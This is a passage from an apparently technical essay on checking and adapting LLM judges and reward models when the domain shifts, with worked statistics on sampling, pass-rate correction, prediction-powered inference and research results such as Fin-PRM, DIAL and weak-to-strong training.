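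Experiments match the theory. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, changing the relation between inputs and labels in ten datasets but leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the datasets the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, ran a similar test with images. Averaging a model's uncertainty over a large batch detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 95.5%. When only the correct labels changed and the images stayed the same, the AUROC was exactly 50%.

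Sanderink also studied a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks linked to AI. The average uncertainty of its predictions was poor at identifying the days when its rankings failed (AUROC about 55%). An index of how well its recent rankings had matched actual returns did better (72%), because the returns served as a kind of label. Even so, a trading strategy that used the index had a lower risk-adjusted return than one that ignored it.

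A move from chat to finance changes both the texts and some of the correct labels. An input detector will probably flag the texts, but only because they are new, not because it can tell whether the judge still labels "liability" correctly. If the developer then trains the judge on unlabelled filings to familiarize it with financial language, the detector may stop flagging the texts while the labelling mistakes remain.

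### A labelled sample

The developer therefore needs experts to grade some of the reports. The study of dietitians and psychologists showed that an automated judge can agree with lay people much more often than with specialists. The developer also has to decide what the experts should grade and how. An accountant can check whether a report treats a lease correctly, but an investor may be better at assessing whether it mentions the important risks.

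The experts and the judge also need the same written criteria and scale. Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers often neglect this. They compared studies that validated LLM judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 and compared several summaries at once. The studies gave their judges other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one didn't define fluency. Under these conditions, a judge may disagree with people because of its instructions.

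The sample should come at random from the 10,000 reports, not from a public benchmark. If the judge matches the experts on 160 of 200 reports, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 800 labels. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If the judge passes no report with an invented profit figure in 200 random reports, it could still be doing so in about 1.5% of them, or 150 of the 10,000.

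A random sample may contain too few reports of the kind that matters most. Suppose 1,000 of the reports are about loss-making companies, and the judge is 60% accurate on these and 90% accurate on the rest. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them, so the margin of error for that group would be 21 points. The developer could instead stratify the sample by drawing 100 reports from each group, which would cut the margin for loss-making companies to under 10 points.

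The overall accuracy then has to weight each group by its true share: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. A simple average would give 75%. Stratifying increases the margin of error for the overall figure from 4.7 to 5.4 points because the sample has fewer reports from the larger group.

Warning signs can help the developer choose the groups. The developer could oversample reports on which a panel of judges disagrees, since these probably contain more errors. But the developer should also label some reports on which the panel is unanimous, because disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

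The developer should also report results for each criterion separately, because a good average can hide a failed criterion, as it did in ValueBlindBench. Chehbouni and colleagues add that LLM judges often mix up criteria, such as fluency and relevance. The developer can check for this by measuring how closely scores for two criteria, such as clarity and factual accuracy, correlate. If the correlation is much stronger in the judge's scores than in the experts', the judge may be basing both scores on the same general impression.

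In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience validating language models for financial institutions. They recommend reporting the worst individual failures as well as the results for each category.

### Correcting the pass rate

The labels can also correct the judge's overall results. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the reports and the developer wants to know how many are really good. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good reports that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad reports that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good reports that the judge passes correctly with bad ones that it passes by mistake:

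observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

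If the judge passes 70% of financial reports, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the true rate of good reports is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 60%. In every 100 reports, the judge passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones. If the developer saves money by reusing the judge's specificity of 0.9 from general chat, the formula gives (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 75%. That is 15 points too high, whereas the uncorrected 70% was only 10 points too high.

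Judges' error rates differ between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges decide whether the reasoning in answers to multiple-choice questions led to the correct choice. The table shows their error rates for answers by one model, Gemma 3 12B.

| Subject | Mistral Large: sensitivity | Mistral Large: specificity | Gemma 4 31B: sensitivity | Gemma 4 31B: specificity |
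|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Biology | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Law | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Engineering | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

Mistral Large passed 72% of the law answers, although only 33% were correct. Correcting the pass rate with the judge's error rates from mathematics would give about 59%. Using its error rates from law did not work either, and gave Fiedler an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38%. No formula can extract much from the verdicts of a judge this poor. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.14 here, so an error of one point in the pass rate changes the estimate by about seven points.

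A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In biology, both judges were better at grading answers from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen, when it was 5 points more accurate. A developer comparing two report-writing models therefore needs labeled reports from both.

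### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few expert labels with many verdicts from a judge. In its simplest form, the developer adds the judge's average error on the labelled sample to its overall result:

true rate ≈ judge's pass rate on all reports + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample).

If the judge passes 70% of all the reports and 70% of the sample, and the experts pass 60% of the sample, the estimate is 60%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

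true rate ≈ experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all reports − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose the sample happens to contain too many good reports, so that the experts pass 64% of it and the judge passes 73%. The best λ for this judge is about 0.57, which lowers the estimate from 64% to about 62%. The best λ is smaller for a worse judge, so PPI++ relies more on the experts. On the law answers, PPI++ gave an estimate of 37%, with an interval from 32% to 42%, using the same labels that had produced the estimate of 2%.

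The table compares the methods for the imagined case, with 200 random expert labels, a true rate of 60%, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.6.

| Method | Margin of error | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 6.8 points | The labelled reports are a random sample of those the judge grades |
| Error-rate correction | 10.9 points | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets |
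| PPI++ | 5.7 points | The labelled reports are a random sample of those the judge grades |

Correcting for this judge's error rates gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although one judge did well enough on an easier test for the correction to help. With PPI++, the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce the margin of error by about a point, as much as some 80 extra expert labels would. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

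The error-rate correction works better when the labels are old. Suppose the experts labelled last quarter's reports, of which 80% were good. With the same error rates, the judge would have passed 80% of them too, so its average error would have been zero. The simple form of prediction-powered inference would leave this quarter's 70% pass rate unchanged, while the error-rate correction would still give the right answer of 60%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations of prior-probability shift, where the share of good outputs changes but the judge's error rates stay the same. A move from chat to finance is likely to change the error rates as well, so both methods would need new labels.

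### Recalibrating confidence

Correcting the pass rate does not show which reports the judge got wrong. To send doubtful cases to an expert, the developer needs a judge whose confidence matches its accuracy on financial reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a reward is not a probability of being correct, so uses like this need a separate step to convert scores into probabilities.

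Platt scaling is a common method for this. It fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled examples so that

probability of being correct = σ(a × score + b).

For a choice between two answers, the score is the difference between their rewards, and b is zero because swapping the answers should simply reverse the probabilities. This is the same as temperature scaling. In general chat, a lead of 2.94 meant 95% confidence. Suppose the experts find that on financial reports, the reward model is right only 75% of the time at that lead. Then a is about 0.37, and the developer would have to raise the minimum lead from 1.4 to 3.7 to keep sending judgments below 80% confidence to an expert.

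This assumes that a larger lead still means a more reliable choice. The labels must also come from the new domain, since fitting a and b to chat examples would only reproduce the old confidence.

Single scores are harder to recalibrate than leads because b can correct for an offset that the reward model adds to every score, but not for one that varies from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a related problem with fixed thresholds. For five of their six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one part of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in a newer dataset. Different models wrote the newer answers, so part of the increase could reflect better answers.

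### Reporting and repeating the check

Readers of the developer's results need to know how much of this work was done to support a figure such as "70% of reports passed". Fiedler recommends stating whether the figure is corrected, which method produced it, and which models' answers the labels cover. The developer should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals for all three numbers. If the sensitivity and specificity are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a formula that gives a better number.

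Yang and colleagues, who audited eight judges, also ask for records of technical failures. In their own experiment with debates between judges, their program counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A. They did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the large change in accuracy came from the debates.

The check also goes out of date. Payzun and colleagues recommend testing a system again whenever a company changes its language model or prompt. Liu and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking the distribution of scores and to look for answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. This monitoring can catch a change in the reports, but a change in accounting rules would still require new labels.

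A small, regular sample of expert labels would be enough to catch a serious failure. With 50 new labels a month, a drop in the judge's accuracy from 80% to 60% would usually show up in the first month, while a drop to 75% would take about five months to exceed the margin of error.

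## Judges and reward models adapted to a domain

If a labelled sample shows that a judge is unreliable on financial reports, the developer can try to adapt it to finance. For example, Fin-PRM, a process reward model trained on financial questions, helped language models answer more finance questions correctly. In one test, however, a reward model trained on mathematics provided most of the same benefit.

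### How Fin-PRM's training steps got their labels

In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from CFLUE, a Chinese benchmark of multiple-choice finance questions with expert-written explanations. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, wrote step-by-step solutions to the training questions. The researchers kept 3,000 solutions, all to questions that a smaller model could answer only when it reasoned first. Qwen3-235B, another general model, then extracted financial terms and their definitions from the experts' explanations to form a knowledge base.

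Each step in a solution received three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Importance:** A small mathematics model continued the solution from that step eight times. The score is the share of these continuations, called rollouts, that reached the correct answer.
- **Quality:** Qwen3-235B rated the step's logic, its correctness and its progress towards the answer.
- **Accuracy:** Qwen3-235B checked whether the step was a valid move towards the known answer, and whether its claims agreed with the knowledge base. The score is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many checks the step passed.

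The combined score is an average that weights each score in proportion to e raised to that score, so higher scores count for more. A step with a combined score above 0.5 gets the label "good".

One CFLUE question asks for the name of a bank's business that stays off the balance sheet and earns non-interest income. The answer is "intermediary business". Suppose a step identifies this business correctly but wrongly adds that it uses the bank's own funds. Six of the eight rollouts reach the right answer, so importance is 0.75. Qwen3-235B rates quality at 0.8 and accepts the step as a valid move, but the false claim fails the knowledge check, so accuracy is 0.5. The weights come to about 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28:

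0.35 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

The step gets the label "good" despite its false claim. If it failed both accuracy checks but kept the same importance and quality ratings, it would score 0.63 and still pass. That combination is probably rare, because the same model runs the checks and rates quality.

Zhu and colleagues publish the combined scores for a real solution to this question. The step that compared the four options and found the answer scored 0.769, while the last step, which only reviewed the earlier ones, scored 0.837. Rollouts may explain the last step's higher score, because the answer is already in the text by then and most continuations will repeat it.

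Each whole solution also has a label, based on

score = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 1.5 × share of the relevant financial terms used.

A solution needs a score above 1.25 to count as good. This threshold was meant to penalise correct answers that show little financial knowledge. But it also passes a wrong answer that uses every relevant term (1.5) and fails a correct answer that uses one term in ten (1.15). A language model trained on such labels could learn to mention more financial terms, just as companies learned to avoid negative terms.

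### Fin-PRM's results

Zhu and colleagues used Fin-PRM to score a large pool of solutions, then fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on the 1,000 with the highest scores. The table shows the model's accuracy on CFLUE test questions.

| How the training solutions were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematics reward model, 7 billion parameters | 56.5% |
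| Mathematics reward model, 72 billion parameters | 57.1% |
| Fin-PRM | 58.2% |

They also tested best-of-N sampling on 1,000 CFLUE questions. With 16 solutions per question, picking the one Fin-PRM scored highest was over five percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The smaller mathematics reward model did worse than majority voting as the number of solutions grew. We would expect this if that model occasionally gave very high scores to bad financial solutions, like the invented forecasts in the earlier example.

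In reinforcement learning, half of the reward came from Fin-PRM and half from whether the final answer was correct. The trained model reached 70.5% on CFLUE and 62.8% on FinQA, another financial benchmark. Zhu and colleagues report a gain of 3.3 points over rewarding correct answers alone. With the mathematics reward model, accuracy fell sharply late in training.

### How much of the gain comes from finance

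In the data-selection test, Fin-PRM beat random selection by 14.4 points, and the mathematics reward model of similar size beat random selection by 12.7. Specialisation in finance can therefore explain at most 1.7 points, or about 12% of Fin-PRM's gain. The results have no margins of error, so even this difference could be partly due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also did not try the simplest filter, keeping only solutions that reach the known correct answer.

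Fin-PRM's remaining lead has several possible causes besides financial knowledge. Its training and test questions both come from the CFLUE benchmark, so it may have learned what good solutions to those questions look like. It also gives each whole solution a score, as well as scoring the steps, and best-of-N accuracy was lower when Zhu and colleagues left out the whole-solution score. They ran no test without the knowledge base. They built Fin-PRM on Qwen3-8B according to the main text, but on the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct according to the appendix. If the main text is right, a newer base model may have helped too. FinBERT raised a similar problem, because careful fine-tuning improved its accuracy about as much as financial pretraining did.

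The results from best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning are better evidence for adaptation, because the mathematics model failed outright in both. But they don't show how much of the benefit came from knowledge of finance and how much from familiarity with CFLUE.

Experts contributed only the answers and explanations that came with the benchmark. General models wrote the solutions, extracted the definitions and produced the scores behind the labels. Zhu and colleagues do not report comparing these labels with experts' own judgments of the steps. If Qwen3-235B is wrong about a point that the explanations do not cover, Fin-PRM will probably learn the same mistake.

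### Reward models trained on many subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *VersaPRM*. They first tested mathematics reward models on college-level questions in 14 subjects. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers took a majority vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With one leading mathematics reward model, the weighted vote beat an unweighted vote by 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

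VersaPRM is a mathematics reward model trained further on about 84,000 solutions from 14 subjects, including law. In law, it improved on an unweighted vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 points for the leading mathematics model.

Part of this gain could have come from familiarity with the benchmark's format. To check, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the mathematics questions and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. Both training sets had the same format, but the version trained on all subjects did better overall and slightly better even in mathematics, so the variety of subjects helped. A similar test for Fin-PRM would compare training on financial questions with training on an equal number of other questions in CFLUE's format.

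Scoring each step of a solution may not be worth the extra work outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models that score steps with models that judge the whole solution. Among models that output only a score, step scoring generally did better in mathematics, where people had labelled the steps. It had no advantage across 14 subjects where a language model had labelled them. The most reliable type wrote an assessment of the whole solution before giving a verdict.

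They attribute this partly to errors in the step labels and partly to the length of the solutions. Suppose a reward model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects any solution containing a step it rejects. If its errors are independent, it will accept about 90% of correct five-step solutions but only about 55% of correct 30-step solutions. It will also reject a solution in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake. Financial analyses are often long, so this problem could affect them.

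*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, instead of whether the step is correct. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics, presumably because coherence depends less on the subject. However, a legal argument can be coherent and still rely on an article that does not exist.

Training a judge on one subject can also make it worse at another. In *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), training on mathematics raised an LLM judge's accuracy in that subject from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding training on code then reduced its mathematics accuracy to 94.0%. The paper's solution is to train a separate specialist for each subject and then train a single judge to imitate them. On average, this judge was about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained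 on all the subjects together.

### DIAL and unlabelled target texts

All these methods need labels in the new domain, although a language model may supply them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL that needs only unlabelled target texts. It adds two components to a language model. A reward head scores answers, and a critic tries to tell source texts from target texts using the language model's internal representations. Training combines two losses:

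- preference loss = the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, averaged over labelled source pairs
- domain loss = average critic score on source texts − average critic score on target texts

The critic learns to maximize the domain loss, under a constraint that keeps its scores from changing too abruptly between similar representations. The maximum approximates the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the source representations to make them coincide with the target ones. The language model learns to minimize this distance. If it succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the domains, and the reward head should be able to apply the preferences it learned from source texts to target texts.

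The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. The last row gives rank correlations with human scores, and the others give accuracy.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
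| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short fragments of arguments to complete essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels when only the language changed. Wu and Choudhury created this covariate shift by machine-translating the same kind of posts and keeping the original preferences. On the essays, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap, and a simpler method that used no target texts did equally well. Grading a complete essay involves qualities, such as organisation, that a short fragment barely shows. Moving from chat answers to company valuations is probably more like moving from fragments to essays than like translation.

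### Why matching cannot repair concept shift

Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on DIAL's error:

target error ≤ source error + (K ÷ 2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts. The proof assumes that a single true reward function applies in both domains. This rules out concept shift from the start.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong without such a guarantee. Suppose each source text is represented by a number from −1 to 0 and is good if that number is above −0.5. Each target text is represented by a number from 1 to 2 and is good if that number is below 1.5. The rule "good if between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every text in both domains correctly.

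Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes the two sets match perfectly, since both fill the range from 0 to 1. But good source texts are now above 0.5 and good target texts are below it. Any rule that is right about a source text at a given number, such as 0.7, is wrong about a target text at the same number. The two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, so a rule with a 5% error rate on the source domain has a 95% error rate on the target domain.

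Matching created the conflict in this example, but under concept shift the conflict exists before any matching. A reward model for both chat and annual reports has to treat "liability" differently in each, so its representation must retain some sign of which domain the text came from. DIAL's domain loss penalises this information. The unlabelled reports also contain no direct evidence that the preferred answer has changed. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar failure. If the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables, the model may match the two categories and learn to choose "not fruit".

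Matching the representations of two domains also causes errors when their label proportions differ, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls it "fundamentally flawed" in this case. If the representations match perfectly, any judge that relies on them passes the same share of texts in both domains. Suppose half of the chat answers are good but only 20% of the financial reports are. A judge that is perfect on chat will then pass half of the reports, so at least 30% of its verdicts on the reports will be wrong.

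### Merging a reward model with a specialist

Another way to save on labels is to combine a general reward model with a language model that somebody has already trained for the domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, average the two models' parameters:

merged parameter = λ × specialist's parameter + (1 − λ) × reward model's parameter.

Both models must come from the same pretrained model so that their parameters correspond. The layer that produces the score comes only from the reward model. Merging a reward model with a mathematics specialist at λ = 0.35 raised its accuracy on mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. In best-of-16 sampling on school mathematics problems, the merge raised the share of correct answers from 35.3% to 40.5%. Merging with a code specialist improved accuracy on code pairs by about five points but did not improve best-of-16 results on programming problems.

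Merging requires no further training, but the developer needs a small labelled set to choose λ, because accuracy drops when λ is too large. Lin, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model directly on such a set, which improved accuracy on that set but hardly at all on other mathematics pairs.

They tested only mathematics and code, where a specialist model that can solve the problem can often identify the right answer. Merging a reward model with a financial model might similarly correct how it treats "liability", but seems less likely to remove a bias towards cheerful summaries, because the financial model may not have learned to avoid that bias either.

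### How long a trained judge stays accurate

An adapted judge may need further training when the models it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They used all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. In each test, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model.

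On competition mathematics, all nine judges did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer answers instead, eight of the nine did worse on the older ones. Familiarity with the answers therefore seems to matter, because newer answers being harder to judge would not explain the second result.

Training a judge on newer answers improved its accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gains were at most two points when the judge only imitated good verdicts, and at least four when it also learned from pairs of good and bad verdicts. Accuracy on older answers changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a retrained judge can usually replace the old one without much loss.

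Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time. When Singh and colleagues gave three existing judges further training on the newer answers, two of them did about as well on those answers as judges trained on them from scratch. The third remained 3.3 points behind. Labeling may take the most effort. A program could label new pairs automatically in this study because the questions had known answers, but experts would have to label new investment reports.

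In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by as much as 10.2 points. They may have partly memorised the correct answers to the training questions. A developer who reuses those questions in a test will therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on new ones.

Response shift can also make a reward model outdated within a single training run, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Wu and Choudhury used DIAL to update a reward model after every round of training, with the language model's latest answers as the unlabelled target texts. On questions that a model should either answer or refuse, the language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model. The correct choice for each question stayed the same, so this is another case without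 concept shift.

### Retrieved evidence

A developer can give a judge search tools instead of training more knowledge into it. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long answers about Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine. The table shows their average accuracy with and without search tools. The small judges in the last two rows are both built on Qwen 2.5 7B, but search tools were not the only difference in their training.

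| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Small judge, general training | 54.2% | Not tested |
| Small judge, trained on these domains | 68.0% | 91.3% |

Tools alone improved the general models by five to nine points, and domain training alone improved the small judge by 14. The combination did far better than either, perhaps because the judge had to learn when to search and how to use the results.

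The 91.3% probably overstates how well this judge would do on ordinary reports. For each question, the same language model wrote one answer with a source document and another without it, and the first counted as better. A judge that finds the same document only has to check which answer matches it. The labels may also be unreliable. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the medical answer labelled better 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either it favoured fluent but unsupported answers, or some answers written without the document really were better. On two outside benchmarks, the trained judge averaged 78.5%, hardly more than the 78.1% of a rival without tools.

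Retrieval makes a judge easier to update when the correct answer changes. After a change in accounting rules, for example, the developer can replace a document instead of collecting new labels and retraining the judge. This works only if the judge finds the current rule and relies on it. The study of altered legal sources suggests that an outdated rule that looks authoritative could also mislead judges.

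### Written criteria

Retrieved facts do not show a judge which faults matter most to experts, such as the premature diagnosis that the psychologist rejected. Experts can write their standards down as criteria, or rubrics.

Zeng and colleagues found that a judge can depend heavily on its prompt. Their prompt defined good, acceptable and bad steps and included the correct answer. When they checked 30 solutions that the language model had labelled entirely correct, they agreed with 83% of the labels. Agreement on these solutions fell to 7% after they removed both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt. Because they removed both at once, the test does not show how much the definitions contributed. The missing answer may explain most of the drop, since reference answers also made a large difference in the financial studies.

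A judge can also learn criteria through training. In an optional part of *RM-OPD*, the specialist judges see written criteria for their subject, such as whether code works or a refusal is justified. The combined judge learns to imitate their assessments without seeing the criteria. It can then apply the criteria without a longer prompt, but changing them requires retraining the judge. Criteria in a prompt take only minutes to revise, so a developer may prefer to keep them there until experts have confirmed on a labelled sample that the judge applies them correctly.

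## Supervising stronger models when the domain changes

Every check and repair described so far needs someone who can recognise a correct answer, if only for a few hundred reports. For some work nobody can do this reliably, so a developer has to validate a judge on tasks that people can check and then rely on it for tasks that they can't. Developers already do a mild version of this routinely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a recent language model whose developers use a reward model to score answers that no program can verify, although people could still check a sample of those answers.

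Researchers study this problem on substitute tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed using tasks that specialists can do but that other people and current AI models cannot do alone. Specialists provide the labels, and the experiment tests whether non-specialists can get the right answers with help from AI. In the paper's first trial, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than people without it.

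### Weak teachers and strong students on new datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used weak-to-strong training to build reward models, then tested them on datasets from which neither the teacher nor the student had learned. The weak teachers were a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. The strong students were models from the same families with eight billion. For each dataset, the researchers followed three steps:

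1. They trained the teacher on half of the training pairs, using the original preference labels.
2. For each remaining pair, the teacher estimated the probability q that the first answer was better.
3. They trained the student to match these estimates by minimising −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where p is the student's own estimate.

Three of the datasets cover helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful) and three cover harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each served as the source in turn, with the other two of its kind as targets. With two model families, this makes 24 transfers. Le and colleagues measured three things:

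- source gain = student's accuracy on the source − teacher's accuracy on the source
- target gain = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target
- net transfer = target gain − any accuracy the student lost on the source, relative to its teacher

They suspected that training on one dataset pulls a student's internal representations towards that dataset's quirks. Their own method, ANCHOR, therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original student and adds a penalty to the training loss:

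total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the student's and the copy's representations of the answer.

They set λ to 0.0001, which is small enough to let the student learn the preferences. Larger values gave worse results. They compared ANCHOR with plain training and two other methods. One encourages the student to make confident predictions so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The other, SEAM, has the strong model write reasons for the weak model to consider before choosing a label.

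The table shows the Qwen models' accuracy when HelpSteer3 was the source.

| Model | HelpSteer3 (source) | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 75.74% | 67.42% | 59.43% |
| Student, plain training | 72.68% | 67.59% | 59.39% |
| Student, confidence method | 73.44% | 71.82% | 57.85% |
| Student, SEAM | 64.15% | 73.21% | 67.63% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 76.07% | 72.11% | 56.82% |
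| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.23% | 71.88% | 58.40% |

The ANCHOR student gained 0.33 points on the source, or about three of the 915 test pairs. On the targets, it gained 4.69 points on UltraFeedback and lost 2.61 on Anthropic Helpful. Because it lost nothing on the source, its net transfer equals its target gain. The plain student roughly matched its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −3.10.

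The four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3. A developer who could check only HelpSteer3 would have chosen ANCHOR, which performed worst of the four on Anthropic Helpful.

The weak teacher's labels accounted for only a small part of the accuracy loss. The strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the weak teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Averaged over all transfers, ANCHOR students were 5.45 points less accurate than strong models trained on the target's own labels. Replacing the teacher's labels with the original source labels would have narrowed this gap by only 0.23 points.

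The example is also the only one of the 24 transfers in which the ANCHOR student did worse than its teacher, and even plain students beat their teachers in 22. The results therefore show that the source gain is a poor guide to the target gain, not that weak-to-strong training generally fails on new datasets. A plain Llama student gained 3.09 points on Anthropic Harmless and nothing on RAIL, while a plain Qwen student lost 0.41 points on UltraFeedback but gained 3.61 on HelpSteer3. Beating the teacher is a low bar, because the teacher is also outside its own domain.

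Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. The 60 comparisons consist of 12 on source gain and two for each of 24 transfers, one on target gain and one on net transfer. On target accuracy alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of the 24 transfers.

All these shifts are between preference datasets, not professions. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. Some of the lost accuracy may be concept shift, meaning that the datasets differ in what counts as helpful. Moving from chat to company valuations could be harder because the subject would change too, but this experiment did not test that. Failures were larger in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where image models trained by weaker ones did worse than their teachers on 11 of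 19 types of image corruption.

### Generalization Analogies

An earlier paper, *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), tried to make such tests systematic, comparing its approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Researchers can't measure how well a reward model does on tasks beyond human judgment, but they can measure how well it handles many loosely similar shifts, such as from easy to hard mathematics. A training method that works across all of these shifts is more likely to work when the tasks are beyond human judgment.

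They built 69 shifts and tested reward models based on LLaMA, with up to 30 billion parameters. In one of the more impressive results, a model trained only to judge answers to Python programming tasks was 84% accurate on questions about US history.

Other shifts tested which rule the model had learned. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, "even though if you did you would receive $100." Reward models often preferred the answer that disobeyed. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour text that resembles what people write on the internet, a preference that usually coincides with following instructions. The largest model's choices matched the correct answer in 66% of test cases, and the answer that the original language model found more predictable in 70%.

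Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but not, on average, on those designed to expose a wrong rule. The researchers collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, and the best of seven training methods scored close to or below chance on six of them. As in the Qwen example, accuracy on familiar data was misleading. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% with training on the target data, compared with 86% for the benchmark's best method, but generalised less well without it.

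Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has a gap, because a model can do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment. A method that works on these tasks may therefore still fail where human judgment is wrong.

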